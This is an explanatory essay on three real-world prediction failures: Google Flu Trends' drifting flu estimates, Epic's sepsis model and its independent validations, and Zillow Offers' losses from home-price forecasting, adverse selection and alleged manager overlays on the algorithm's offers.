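Lazer's team thought that algorithm dynamics, in this case changes to Google's search engine, were a more likely cause. Google's search blog reported 86 changes in June and July 2012 alone. In June 2011 the company announced that it had begun suggesting related searches, so someone who looked up flu might be offered a search for flu treatments. In February 2012 it said that people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough" would see possible diagnoses, which might prompt them to search again to tell flu from a cold.

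The team called such changes "blue team" dynamics because the provider itself alters the data while running its business. In "red team" dynamics, users manipulate the data for their own ends. For example, political campaigns try to make a candidate trend on Twitter because they know journalists are watching. The team saw no sign of red-team manipulation in Google Flu Trends.

The dates fit this explanation well, since the long run of overestimates began in August 2011, two months after the announcement about related searches, and a permanent change to a website would cause a lasting error. Lazer's team also used Google Correlate to find that searches for flu treatments and for ways to tell a cold from the flu closely followed the model's errors. The 2009 update was also exposed to such changes, because searches for specific symptoms, such as "fever", made up 39% of its search volume before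 the pandemic.

But this evidence is still circumstantial. Google made so many changes that some were bound to come shortly before the errors began. Searches about treatments would also rise if anxious readers of the news looked for remedies, so their correlation with the errors can't show which explanation is right. Google could have settled the question by comparing users who saw the new suggestions with users who did not. If it did, it did not publish the result.

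### A model left to run

Whatever changed people's searches, Google could have corrected the estimates as the CDC's figures came in, but it did not do so until Flu Trends' last season. Google trained the original model and the 2009 update on official data, then did not use newer official data to correct their estimates. Stefansen (2014), in *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine*, says this in announcing the final revision, which did use the CDC's figures as the season progressed.

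Google's statements about how often it retrained the model contradict one another. Cook and colleagues wrote in 2011 that Google updated its flu models every year and would continue to. Copeland and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they had not updated the model annually because the 2009 version was doing well. Stefansen then said the model had been "retrained just once per year". The public record supports Copeland and colleagues, since it shows no revisions between autumn 2009 and August 2013.

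Of all the explanations, this is the one that outsiders could test properly. They did not need the queries, only the published estimates and the CDC's figures. Lazer's team found that one week's error predicted the next week's, which means that a simple correction would have removed part of it. Martin and colleagues showed how little was needed. Their formula was

Fₜ = Pₜ₋₁ · [1 + c · (Gₜ − Gₜ₋₁) / Gₜ₋₁]

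where F is the corrected estimate for this week, P is the CDC's first published figure for last week, and G is Google's estimate. Suppose the CDC reported 4% last week and Google's estimate has since gone from 8% to 9%, a rise of 12.5%. With c = 0.65, the value that fitted best, the corrected estimate rises by 8.1%, to about 4.3%. It makes no difference that Google's level is twice too high, because the formula uses only the percentage change.

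This correction lowers the estimated peak for 2012/13 from 10.6% to 5.9%, compared with the true 6.1%. Martin and colleagues calculated the correction after the season, but they also checked whether it could have been done in time. When they fitted c only to data from before that season, they got 0.66, which is practically the same. The value was less stable elsewhere, ranging from 0.35 to 1.0 across ten regions and rising to 1.1 for the revised model of 2013/14.

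Retraining between seasons would have helped less. When Copeland and colleagues refitted the production model on data from 2003 to 2012, it estimated 8.2% for the worst week of January 2013, compared with 10.6% from the live model and 4.5% from the CDC. Retraining would have removed only about two-fifths of the error. A more elaborate statistical method lowered the estimate to 5.8%, but they chose it after seeing the problem season.

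That result matters for a more recent argument about timing. Hoffman, Salerno and colleagues (2025), in *Some models are useful, but when?*, ask when the owner of a predictive model should keep it, recalibrate it with a small new sample, or pay to refit it from scratch. They score each option by

U = −E(MSE) − (λ/2)·σ²ᵣ − (θ/2)·σ²ₐ

MSE is the mean squared error of the quantity the owner wants to estimate. The term σ²ᵣ is the variation in that error from ordinary sampling, and σ²ₐ is the variation from not knowing how far the model has drifted. The owner picks λ and θ according to how much each kind of uncertainty matters. A cautious owner with a high θ will tend to refit, because the benefit of recalibrating an old model is hard to predict.

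Hoffman and colleagues applied this method to Google Flu Trends, using only the years of data that Google would have had at each point. For 2008, nearly every choice of λ and θ favoured keeping the model. For 2009, the choices were evenly split between recalibrating and refitting, and for 2011 nearly all favoured refitting. They conclude that Google should have refitted the model at some point in 2008–2009 and definitely before 2011.

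The direction of this result is believable, but the dates are not very firm. The researchers had to assume Google's costs, which are unknown, and they studied one region around New York. They also assumed that a newly fitted model would be about as accurate as the old one was when new. But the model Google refitted in 2009 later produced the worst error of all. Copeland and colleagues' retraining experiment suggests that another refit before the 2012/13 season would still have left the estimate far too high, so the model needed corrections during the season.

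Santillana and colleagues tried that with search data alone. Every week they refitted a model with a separate weight for each of 100 public search terms, using the CDC's figures up to two weeks earlier. In 2012/13 the model was closer to the truth than Google Flu Trends every week, with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points instead of 2.2. It also overshot the peak, estimating 7.7%, but adjusted within two weeks of the first sign of error, for example by giving less weight to "flu incubation" and more to "flu symptoms". Its correlation for the season was 0.919, slightly lower than Google's 0.927.

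### Last week's figure as a rival

Google's original paper reported no baseline. Lazer's team supplied one by predicting each week's flu level from the time of year and CDC figures at least two weeks old. This baseline had an average error of 0.311 percentage points, compared with 0.486 for Google Flu Trends. A model that combined Google Flu Trends with the older CDC figures had an average error of 0.232. Even three-week-old CDC data predicted the current level better than Google Flu Trends did.

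An even simpler rule does well. In *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) used a rule that requires no fitting. It predicts that each week's share of flu-related visits will equal the share in the most recent week. From March 2007 to August 2015, the rule's average error was 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.38 for Google Flu Trends. Google looks better here than in the earlier comparison because the bad winter makes up a smaller part of the longer period.

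This test was slightly unfair to Google. The researchers had used the CDC's final, corrected figures, but the first figure available for any week is based on incomplete reports. When they repeated the test with first-release data, the rule still led, but the gap shrank to 0.27 against 0.42. Google also published estimates daily, while the CDC's figure for the previous week came out only on Friday.

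Katsikopoulos and colleagues argued for simplicity in general, because a complex model can overfit, while a simple rule has no adjustable numbers to get wrong and works well when the world changes unpredictably. They recommended testing every big-data model against simple rules, and the forecasters who replied to them agreed with that recommendation.

The lesson about simplicity was more disputed. Castle (2021), in *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, replied that the rule does better because it adapts. Suppose the typical flu level suddenly moves from 2% to 5%. A fixed model still centred on 2% will be about three points too low every week until somebody refits it. The rule is three points too low for one week, then starts from the new level. A model that always predicts the long-run average is just as simple and would be useless here. However, adapting this way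 also carries each week's random noise into the next estimate, and the rule always lags behind when an epidemic is growing exponentially.

Castle also denied that a large pool of candidates must lead to overfitting. If someone tests 10,000 irrelevant variables and keeps only those with results that would occur by chance one time in 10,000, one will survive on average. By the same arithmetic, a pool of 50 million requires a threshold of one in 50 million. As the earlier calculations showed, four winters of data provide too few independent observations to meet that threshold easily.

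Ben Taieb and Taylor objected in *On big data models for infectious disease forecasting* that the comparison covered only one data series, too little to support a general preference for simple rules. They also wanted forecasts to include probabilities, and they favoured combining several models so that overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out.

I think Castle has the better of the argument over why Google lost.

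Santillana and colleagues' model had 100 adjustable weights, while Google's had two numbers. Their model was far more accurate than Google's because they refitted it every week.

### What the searches added

Yang, Santillana and Kou showed in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* that search data can be useful, even though a rule without it could beat Google Flu Trends. ARGO combines past CDC figures, including those from the same time a year earlier, with public data on individual Google search terms. Each week it refits all its weights to the latest two years of data and drops search terms that add nothing, keeping an average of 14 out of 100.

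The table divides each method's average error by that of "same as last week", so a number below 1 beats the rule.

| Method | March 2009–July 2015 | 2009 pandemic | 2012/13 | 2014/15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 1.83 | 0.78 | 5.03 | 0.77 |
| Searches alone, refitted weekly | 1.05 | 0.72 | 1.03 | 0.82 |
| Last three CDC figures | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Last three CDC figures and Google Flu Trends | 0.89 | 0.57 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
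| ARGO | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.53 |

Google's good score for the pandemic comes from the rebuilt model, which was trained partly on data from that outbreak. Over the whole period, refitting a search-only model every week made it about as accurate as the rule, and a model using only recent CDC figures did slightly better. ARGO, which used both kinds of data, cut the error by about a third.

These are retrospective results. Yang and colleagues gave ARGO only the data available before each week, and the results held up when they used the CDC's unrevised figures. But they designed the model knowing how Google Flu Trends had failed. ARGO also missed the 2012/13 peak by a week, and the researchers warn that an abrupt change to the search engine would make ARGO less accurate until it adjusted.

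Other teams found the same benefit with different methods. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* reports that adding Google's estimates to past flu levels reduced the average error by 16.0% to 52.7%, depending on how much history the model used. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, corrected Google's estimates with the previous weeks' official figures, using only data available at the time. This cut the mean squared error by 44% over four ordinary seasons and by 89% in 2012/13. The corrected estimates also improved forecasts up to four weeks ahead.

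Kandula and Shaman argue that critics judged Google Flu Trends against a goal it was never meant to meet, since its designers had offered it as a supplement to official surveillance. That matches the designers' stated intentions, but Google published the estimates as a stand-alone figure and for six years left out the official data that would have kept them accurate. Searches did contain useful information about flu, but the estimates failed because they relied on searches alone, with weights that stayed fixed while people's searches changed. Google's final version used CDC data during the season, and its average error in 2014/15 was 23% lower than that of the one-number rule, but the company closed the site in summer 2015.

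## The Epic sepsis model: a vendor's accuracy figure checked by hospitals

Google published its flu estimates, so anyone could compare them with the CDC's figures. Few outsiders could check a sepsis model from Epic Systems, one of the largest American suppliers of electronic health records, because its predictions stayed in hospitals' files. Hundreds of hospitals were using the model by 2021, when researchers at one of them published a large independent test and found the model much less accurate than Epic had reported.

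Sepsis is an extreme immune reaction to infection that damages organs. *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (Halamka and Cerrato, 2022) reports that more than 1.7 million adults in the United States develop it each year, and at least 350,000 of them die in hospital or go into hospice care. Early antibiotics save lives, but the first signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, have many other causes. A model that warned doctors even a few hours sooner could be very useful.

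### How the model spread

Epic built the first version from the records of three health systems. Its inputs include patients' age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and procedures. The model is a logistic regression, which adds up the inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and turns the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ))

This is the same kind of formula that Google used for flu, with many inputs instead of one. Epic fitted it with a penalty on large weights, which helps prevent overfitting. The software gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. In most hospitals that have published results, it recalculates the score several times an hour. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8 but let each hospital choose.

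Epic's record software was already in 56% of US hospitals and health systems, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, so many could add the model to a system they already had. They also had a reason to want it because federal agencies judge hospitals on sepsis. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* notes that the model did not need Food and Drug Administration review, and that nobody had to report to a central body when such software failed a patient.

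Epic's documents reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. AUC, also called AUROC, is here the chance that a septic patient gets a higher score than a patient without sepsis. Suppose two septic patients score 9 and 4, and three patients without sepsis score 7, 3 and 1. Pairing each septic patient with each of the others makes six pairs, and the septic patient scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is about 0.83. An AUC of 0.83 does not mean the model is right about 83% of patients, and it does not show how many alerts will be false.

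An early public check, *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019), tested the model on 8,206 stays at five Colorado hospitals. One author worked for Epic. The AUC was 0.73, a little below Epic's range but better than the 0.62 of the simple warning score the hospitals already used. However, the model typically reached the alert threshold seven hours after staff drew blood for a first lactate test, which doctors often order because they suspect sepsis. Bennett and colleagues noted that the model didn't run in emergency departments, which may explain some of the delay. Even so, the delay was a warning sign two years before the larger study.

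### What an alert was worth at Michigan

The larger study, published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021, covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. The researchers defined sepsis by criteria close to those of the CDC and Medicare. They found an AUC of 0.63. With the hospital's alert threshold of 6, the results were as follows:

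| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. For a doctor who receives an alert, what matters is the chance that this patient has or will develop sepsis. It depends on three numbers:

P(sepsis | alert) = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b))

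Here s is the share of septic patients who trigger an alert (0.33), f is the share of other patients who trigger one (0.17), and b is the base rate, the share of all patients who get sepsis (0.066). With these values, an alert raised a patient's chance of sepsis from about 7% to 12%, and doctors would have to examine eight flagged patients to find one case.

The low base rate explains much of this. Even if the model had caught every case, only 29% of its alerts would have been right, because it also flagged 17% of the much larger group of patients without sepsis. With its actual hit rate and false-alarm rate, 33% of alerts would have been right on a ward where 20% of patients had sepsis. In Bennett and colleagues' study, where 18% of stays had a billing code for sepsis, 44% of alerts were right.

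The figure of eight examinations per case is also favourable to the model, because it includes only the first alert for each patient and counts sepsis at any later point in the stay. If doctors re-examined patients every time the score was high, looking for sepsis within the next four hours, they would need 109 examinations to find one case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

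Many of the 843 patients the model caught were already getting treatment. Only 183 of them had not received timely antibiotics, or about one in every 38 patients with an alert. Pew Charitable Trusts says the model found 7% of the septic patients whose antibiotics were late, but 183 is 7% of all septic patients. Healthcare Innovation reports that 60% of the patients the model missed still got timely antibiotics, which leaves about 680 whom neither the model nor the doctors caught in time. So the model found roughly a fifth of the patients whose treatment was late, which is more than Pew's 7% but still few for nearly 7,000 alerts.

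### Predicting what doctors already suspect

Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, attributed the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic counted patients as septic if the hospital had billed for sepsis, and hospitals bill in different ways. It also set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Singh said Epic had built a model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognized, at the time they recognized it. Hospitals wanted warnings about cases that doctors had not yet noticed, so this is a problem of construct validity.

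The first version of the model made this worse by using antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor might suspect an infection at noon, order blood tests, and start antibiotics at one o'clock. The model's score might then jump at half past one, partly because of the antibiotics, before the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at two o'clock. A researcher who counts every score before two o'clock would credit the model with a correct prediction, even though the doctor learned nothing from it.

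*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of the model's performance came from such late predictions. The researchers used 77,582 Michigan hospital stays from 2018 to 2020. Patients developed sepsis in 4.9% of them. For each stay, the researchers took the model's highest score up to a cut-off, then moved the cut-off earlier. The earliest cut-off was the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test that suggested doctors were looking for or treating sepsis.

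| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before doctors' first relevant order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

At the same hospital, the same model scored either above the range Epic reported or no better than chance, depending on which predictions were counted. In the last row, which counts only predictions made before doctors acted, 5% of alerts were correct. Since 5% of all patients got sepsis, patients with an alert were no more likely to get it than the average patient.

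Some of that drop would have happened to any model, because records contain less information early in a stay. To estimate how much, Kamran and colleagues built a simple baseline from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, leaving out anything doctors had ordered. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 with the earlier cut-off, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The lack of early data may therefore explain more than half of Epic's drop, and reliance on doctors' orders the rest. An order also doesn't always mean that staff suspected sepsis, since they may take a lactate sample as part of a standard set of tests.

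This resembles leakage, but a live test would not have exposed it, because an antibiotic order is real, current data that a live system can use. The prediction is still useless, since the doctor has already acted. Testers also have to compare the time of each prediction with the time when the doctor acted.

### Other hospitals and other patients

The model's accuracy also varied between hospitals. A study of nine hospitals, described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that it did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, which are the hospitals that most need help with sepsis.

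Covid then changed the patient population at every hospital at once. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts before and after each health system's first Covid case. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before that case to 21% three weeks after it. The total number of daily alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

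Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which alone could raise the proportion of patients with alerts. The researchers did not measure whether the alerts were correct. Kamran and colleagues cite other work in which the model ranked patients about equally well whether or not they had Covid. This distribution shift may therefore have barely lowered the AUC while giving nurses more alerts than they could manage.

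An editorial published with the 2021 Michigan study cited this kind of variation as a reason for external validation. It argued that a model can succeed in one place or period and fail in another, so hospitals should employ data scientists to test models on their own patients, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. The editorial said this testing would become harder as models grew more complex, and called for developers to publish a model's performance, variables and test settings, or share code and data on request. Local testing is expensive, though. A university hospital has researchers who can do it, but a small hospital may have nobody, and it can't simply use the university's result if accuracy depends on the patients.

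### Epic's reply

Epic told Fierce Healthcare that the Michigan researchers had ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model, and that they had used a low threshold. The company said a threshold of 6 suited a rapid-response team that wanted to flag more patients, while a higher one would give doctors and nurses fewer false alerts. That is true, but a higher threshold would also have missed more than the 67% of cases missed at 6. It would not have changed the AUC, which depends only on how the model ranks patients. Epic's point about tuning is stronger, but it also implies that hospitals could not expect Epic's published accuracy if they simply switched the model on.

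Epic also objected that the researchers had defined sepsis differently. Singh agreed that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but thought its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. Epic responded to the charge of secrecy by saying that customers could see the full formula and the accuracy figures. Outside researchers could see them only if they worked for a customer.

The company's strongest argument was that patients had benefited. It cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked the model to a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths. A before-and-after study published in 2023 found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced alerts based on the model. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, explain why the 2023 result may be misleading. The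 study used billing codes to identify sepsis, and a hospital that pays more attention to sepsis will diagnose more mild cases. Suppose 24 of 100 diagnosed patients die. If doctors also diagnose 50 milder cases, and all of those patients survive, the death rate falls to 16% even though the number of deaths hasn't changed.

The model's most direct benefit would be faster treatment, but Kamran and colleagues cite a study in which septic patients got antibiotics no sooner when their hospital used it. The model beat simple rules in Colorado, but Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny* describes a 2023 study in which it missed more cases and raised alerts later than two standard checklists.

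### The redesigned model

In 2022 Epic released a second version that dealt with several of these criticisms. According to company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, Epic recommended that hospitals train the model on their own data before use, adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, and made the model rely less on antibiotic orders. The new version replaces the single weighted sum with many small decision trees, each fitted to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones.

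Three evaluations published in 2026 tested it on large numbers of patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues studied four health systems that had adjusted the model to their own data and put it into use (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). Dutta and colleagues ran a locally trained version at Mass General Brigham without showing clinicians the scores. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues examined Epic's general version, without local training, at three Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston, where clinicians also did not see the scores (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*). The last column of the table shows how many alerts were right at a threshold that caught about 60% of cases.

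| Evaluation | Hospital visits | AUC | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 227,091 | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 | 0.89 | 20% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 | 0.86 | 14.5% |

This time Epic's claim held up. The company had told Wong and colleagues to expect an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86. Wong and colleagues also ran the old model on the same patients, and it did worse than the new one at every site, with AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84. When they counted only scores from before doctors ordered antibiotics, cultures or lactate tests, the new model's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues found that the AUC did not fall when they left out scores that came after orders for cultures or antibiotics. It fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order.

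Easy cases partly explain the high AUCs. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of the visits were by emergency patients who went home, few of whom were ever likely to have sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. Wong and colleagues had to exclude up to 30% of septic patients at one site because those patients met the criteria in the first hour, before a blood count was available, and the model is unreliable without one.

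Alerts may also help create the cases they predict. All three studies used a definition of sepsis that requires doctors to have ordered cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts those orders, a patient may count as septic partly because of the alert. Google's changes to its search engine may have affected its flu data in a similar way. Wong and colleagues found no rise in sepsis rates after the new model arrived, which is reassuring, and the silent tests avoid the problem.

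Tuttle and colleagues raised a different objection, to judging the model by one score per patient. For a septic patient, they took the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for anyone else, the highest score of the whole stay. Researchers can identify those eight hours only in hindsight, and the method doesn't count a false alert two days earlier. So Tuttle and colleagues also checked every hour whether the patient's latest scores predicted sepsis within the next eight hours. The AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and false alerts per true alert rose from 6 to 24. When they simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do, the AUC was 0.53. A similar check by Wong and colleagues gave much higher AUCs, 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours, perhaps because their hospitals had adjusted the model to local data.

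An alert that comes several hours before a patient meets the sepsis criteria may still be too late, because a good doctor might already have started treatment. At Wong and colleagues' sites, the model's correct alerts came a median of 1.9 to 10.3 hours before patients met the criteria. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before the patients met the criteria.

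Neither Wong and colleagues nor Dutta and colleagues measured whether patients did better with the second version. By Epic's count, 95 health care organizations used that version in August 2025, and more than 100 still used the first.

### Sepsis tools with evidence of benefit

There is better evidence that other sepsis systems help patients. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found that patients' risk of death was 19% lower with an alert system, with a margin of error from 9% to 29%. The best-known AI example is TREWS, from Johns Hopkins University. Smith's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* discusses three studies of TREWS published in *Nature Medicine*. One followed patients at several hospitals as staff used the system. Among septic patients whom TREWS identified before they received antibiotics,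 those whose alert a clinician promptly confirmed were less likely to die. The study did not assign prompt responses at random, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. Kennedy's *Epic Sepsis Model Predictions May Have Limited Clinical Utility* reports that sepsis deaths at the University of California San Diego fell after emergency departments began using the COMPOSER system.

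## Zillow Offers: price estimates that were acted on

Zillow, the most visited property website in the United States, used its own price predictions to buy houses, whereas Epic's model only advised doctors, who could ignore it. Zillow began buying in 2018 and gave up in November 2021, after paying more for thousands of houses than it expected to get back. The popular explanation that its algorithm failed is partly true, but Zillow's published accuracy figure had never measured what the business needed, and investors later alleged that managers had raised the algorithm's offers to buy more houses.

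### The Zestimate and its published error

The Zestimate, launched in 2006, is Zillow's automatic estimate of what a home is worth now. It combines past sales, tax assessments and public records with details such as location and floor area. In Zillow's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to US regulators for 2021, the company put the median error at 2.65% for homes listed for sale and 7.26% for homes that were not. The error for one home is

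|estimate − sale price| / sale price

and the median is the middle value when the errors are sorted by size. The houses that Zillow itself sold in 2021 fetched $387,600 on average. At that price, half the estimates for unlisted homes would miss by more than about $28,000, and half of those for listed homes by more than about $10,000. Listed homes are probably easier because somebody who has seen the house has already put a price on it.

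The median error of Zillow's estimates was 13.6% in 2006 and later fell to 8%, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Are Zillow's home price estimates accurate?* A free estimate with that error is useful to a homeowner who is merely curious.

This figure doesn't show whether estimates are too high or too low, or whether they tend to be wrong in the same direction at the same time. Someone who buys houses at the estimated price needs to know both. A firm that overpays by $28,000 on half of its 10,000 houses and underpays by the same amount on the other half breaks even, but it loses more than $100 million if it overpays by only 3% on every house, even though each error is less than half the usual size.

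### From showing prices to paying them

When Zillow Offers started in 2018, Zillow bought houses for cash, repaired them, resold them and earned a fee (BloombergQuint, *Zillow Wants to Flip Your House*). The fee was 5% to 9%, according to Fortune (2022). After pilots in Phoenix and Las Vegas, chief executive Rich Barton told investors to expect up to $20 billion in annual revenue within three to five years. In *Introducing a new and improved Zestimate algorithm*, Zillow called its commitment to accuracy a key factor in expanding Zillow Offers.

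At first, specialist analysts helped set the offers. In early 2021, Zillow tied its offers more directly to the Zestimate by inviting the owners of more than 500,000 homes in 20 markets to sell for their Zestimates. Zillow sent an inspector only after the owner had accepted (Claims Journal, 2021).

Zillow also needed to predict future prices. A Zestimate gives a house's estimated current value, but Zillow had to repair and resell each house, so its profit depended on the price some months later. Fortune (2021) reported that Barton said the program rested on forecasting prices accurately three to six months ahead. The Zestimate's median error did not measure that accuracy. Zillow tested its approach on historical data, but on the investor call announcing the closure, Zillow (2021) said its forecasts had been wrong in both directions by more than it had modelled.

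### The collapse

Zillow's annual report shows how fast the business grew and how much it lost. The last two rows cover Zillow's Homes division, which was almost entirely Zillow Offers.

| | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Houses sold | 5,337 | 15,436 |
| Average selling price | $320,500 | $387,600 |
| Gross margin | 5% | −2% |
| Loss before tax | $320 million | $881 million |

In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 houses and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). On October 18 it stopped signing new contracts for the rest of the year, citing limited capacity to renovate and process houses. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that Zillow was offering about 7,000 houses to institutional investors for roughly $2.8 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021). The next day, November 2, Zillow announced that it would close Zillow Offers and cut a quarter of its roughly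 8,000 employees.

In that announcement, Zillow (2021) wrote down the value of its houses by about $304 million because it had bought them for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on houses it had yet to buy. "The unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated," Barton said.

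The write-down for the whole year was $407.9 million, well below the November figures, and Zillow reported that its fourth-quarter losses on houses were lower than expected. So its forecast of its losses was wrong too, this time because it was too pessimistic. The write-down was less than half of the division's total loss. Zillow Offers had also lost money in 2020, before the overpaying began.

### When price growth slowed

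House prices rose unusually fast during the pandemic, but the rise slowed in the second half of 2021. This was a distribution shift in which the relation between inputs and outcome changed. An identical house on the same street now gained less value in the months after Zillow bought it.

Suppose a firm pays $400,000 for a house and plans to sell it four months later. Prices have lately risen by 1.5% a month, so it expects to get about $424,500. If growth slows to 0.5% a month, it gets about $408,100. Even though its estimate of the house's current value was perfect, the firm gets about $16,400 less than it expected, perhaps enough to wipe out its profit after repairs and selling costs. The same slowdown affects every house it bought that month, so buying more of them doesn't average out the error.

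Google could have corrected its flu estimates every week as official figures arrived, but a company that buys houses waits months to learn whether it paid too much, and it can't return them. In the third quarter of 2021 Zillow bought about three houses for each one it sold, so it still owned most of its purchases when the first bad results came in. The renovation backlog made this worse, because Zillow had to forecast prices further ahead for houses that waited longer for repairs.

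According to Lambert (2021), in *Zillow changes its 2022 real estate outlook*, Zillow forecast in September 2021 that American house prices would rise another 11.7% over the next twelve months, but had already changed that forecast by mid-November.

### Adverse selection

Even in a steady market, a firm that makes offers from a model's estimates doesn't buy a random sample of houses, because owners decide which offers to accept. They often know things that aren't in the model's data, such as whether the basement floods or what a neighbour's house actually sold for. Mind Matters (2021) explained shortly after the closure that owners tend to accept an offer that is too high and go to a local agent if it is too low, so on average the firm pays too much, a problem economists call adverse selection.

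It can happen even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning right on average. Imagine 300 houses, each worth exactly $400,000. The model overestimates a third of them by $30,000, underestimates a third by $30,000 and gets the rest right. The firm offers the estimated price.

| Offer | Houses | Owners who accept | Overpayment per house |
|---|---|---|---|
| $430,000 | 100 | 60 | $30,000 |
| $400,000 | 100 | 30 | $0 |
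| $370,000 | 100 | 10 | −$30,000 |

The average offer is $400,000, exactly what the houses are worth. But the firm gets only 100 of them, at an average price of $415,000, and overpays by $1.5 million in total. In general, if e is the error in an offer and a(e) is the share of owners who accept an offer with that error, then

average error on houses bought = E[e · a(e)] / E[a(e)]

where E is the average over all the houses that got an offer. If owners accepted good and bad offers equally often, a would be the same for every e, and the errors would cancel. They don't cancel here because a rises with e.

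The median absolute error is $30,000, or 7.5%, both for all 300 houses and for the 100 that the firm bought, so the problem does not show up in it. A firm could check its published accuracy on its own purchases, find it unchanged, and still be losing $15,000 a house.

The firm has some defences. A fee can cover the average overpayment, if enough is left for repairs, commissions and interest. An inspection can uncover a bad roof. The firm can also lower all its offers, but then it loses some of the owners whose houses it had priced correctly. Some owners will accept a low price for a quick and certain sale, as ten do in the example, but a company that wants thousands of houses a month can't rely on them alone.

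The cost of adverse selection to Zillow is unknown because the company's accounts do not separate it from other pricing errors. Adverse selection cannot explain the timing by itself, because owners could turn down low offers in 2018 just as easily as in 2021. Rapidly rising home prices may have covered the cost until price growth slowed.

### What managers did to the offers

Investors who sued Zillow gave a different account of the collapse, which the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington summarizes in its *Order* (2024). They alleged that by early 2021 Zillow was falling behind rival home-buying firms, so it launched Project Ketchup to catch up. Managers began adding "overlays" to the algorithm's prices, raising offers by as much as 7%, and purchases more than doubled in one quarter. Zillow told investors that the growth came from better pricing models and strong demand.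 The investors also alleged that Zillow created the renovation backlog by cutting the rates it paid contractors, many of whom then took on less work.

In the 300-house example, suppose such an overlay adds 7% to every offer, and the number of owners who accept rises to 95, 70 and 35 in the three groups. The firm now buys 200 houses instead of 100, but it overpays by about $37,600 on each. Its total loss is $7.5 million, five times what it was before, even though the model has not changed.

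The real figures are similar in size. Zillow owned about 9,800 houses at the closure and had about 8,200 more under contract, according to RISMedia (2021). The year's write-down averages about $22,700 for each of those 18,000 houses, or just under 6% of the average selling price. Overlays near the 7% maximum could account for all of that. The comparison is rough because the typical overlay was presumably smaller, and because a write-down counts losses on houses worth less than they cost without subtracting gains on the others.

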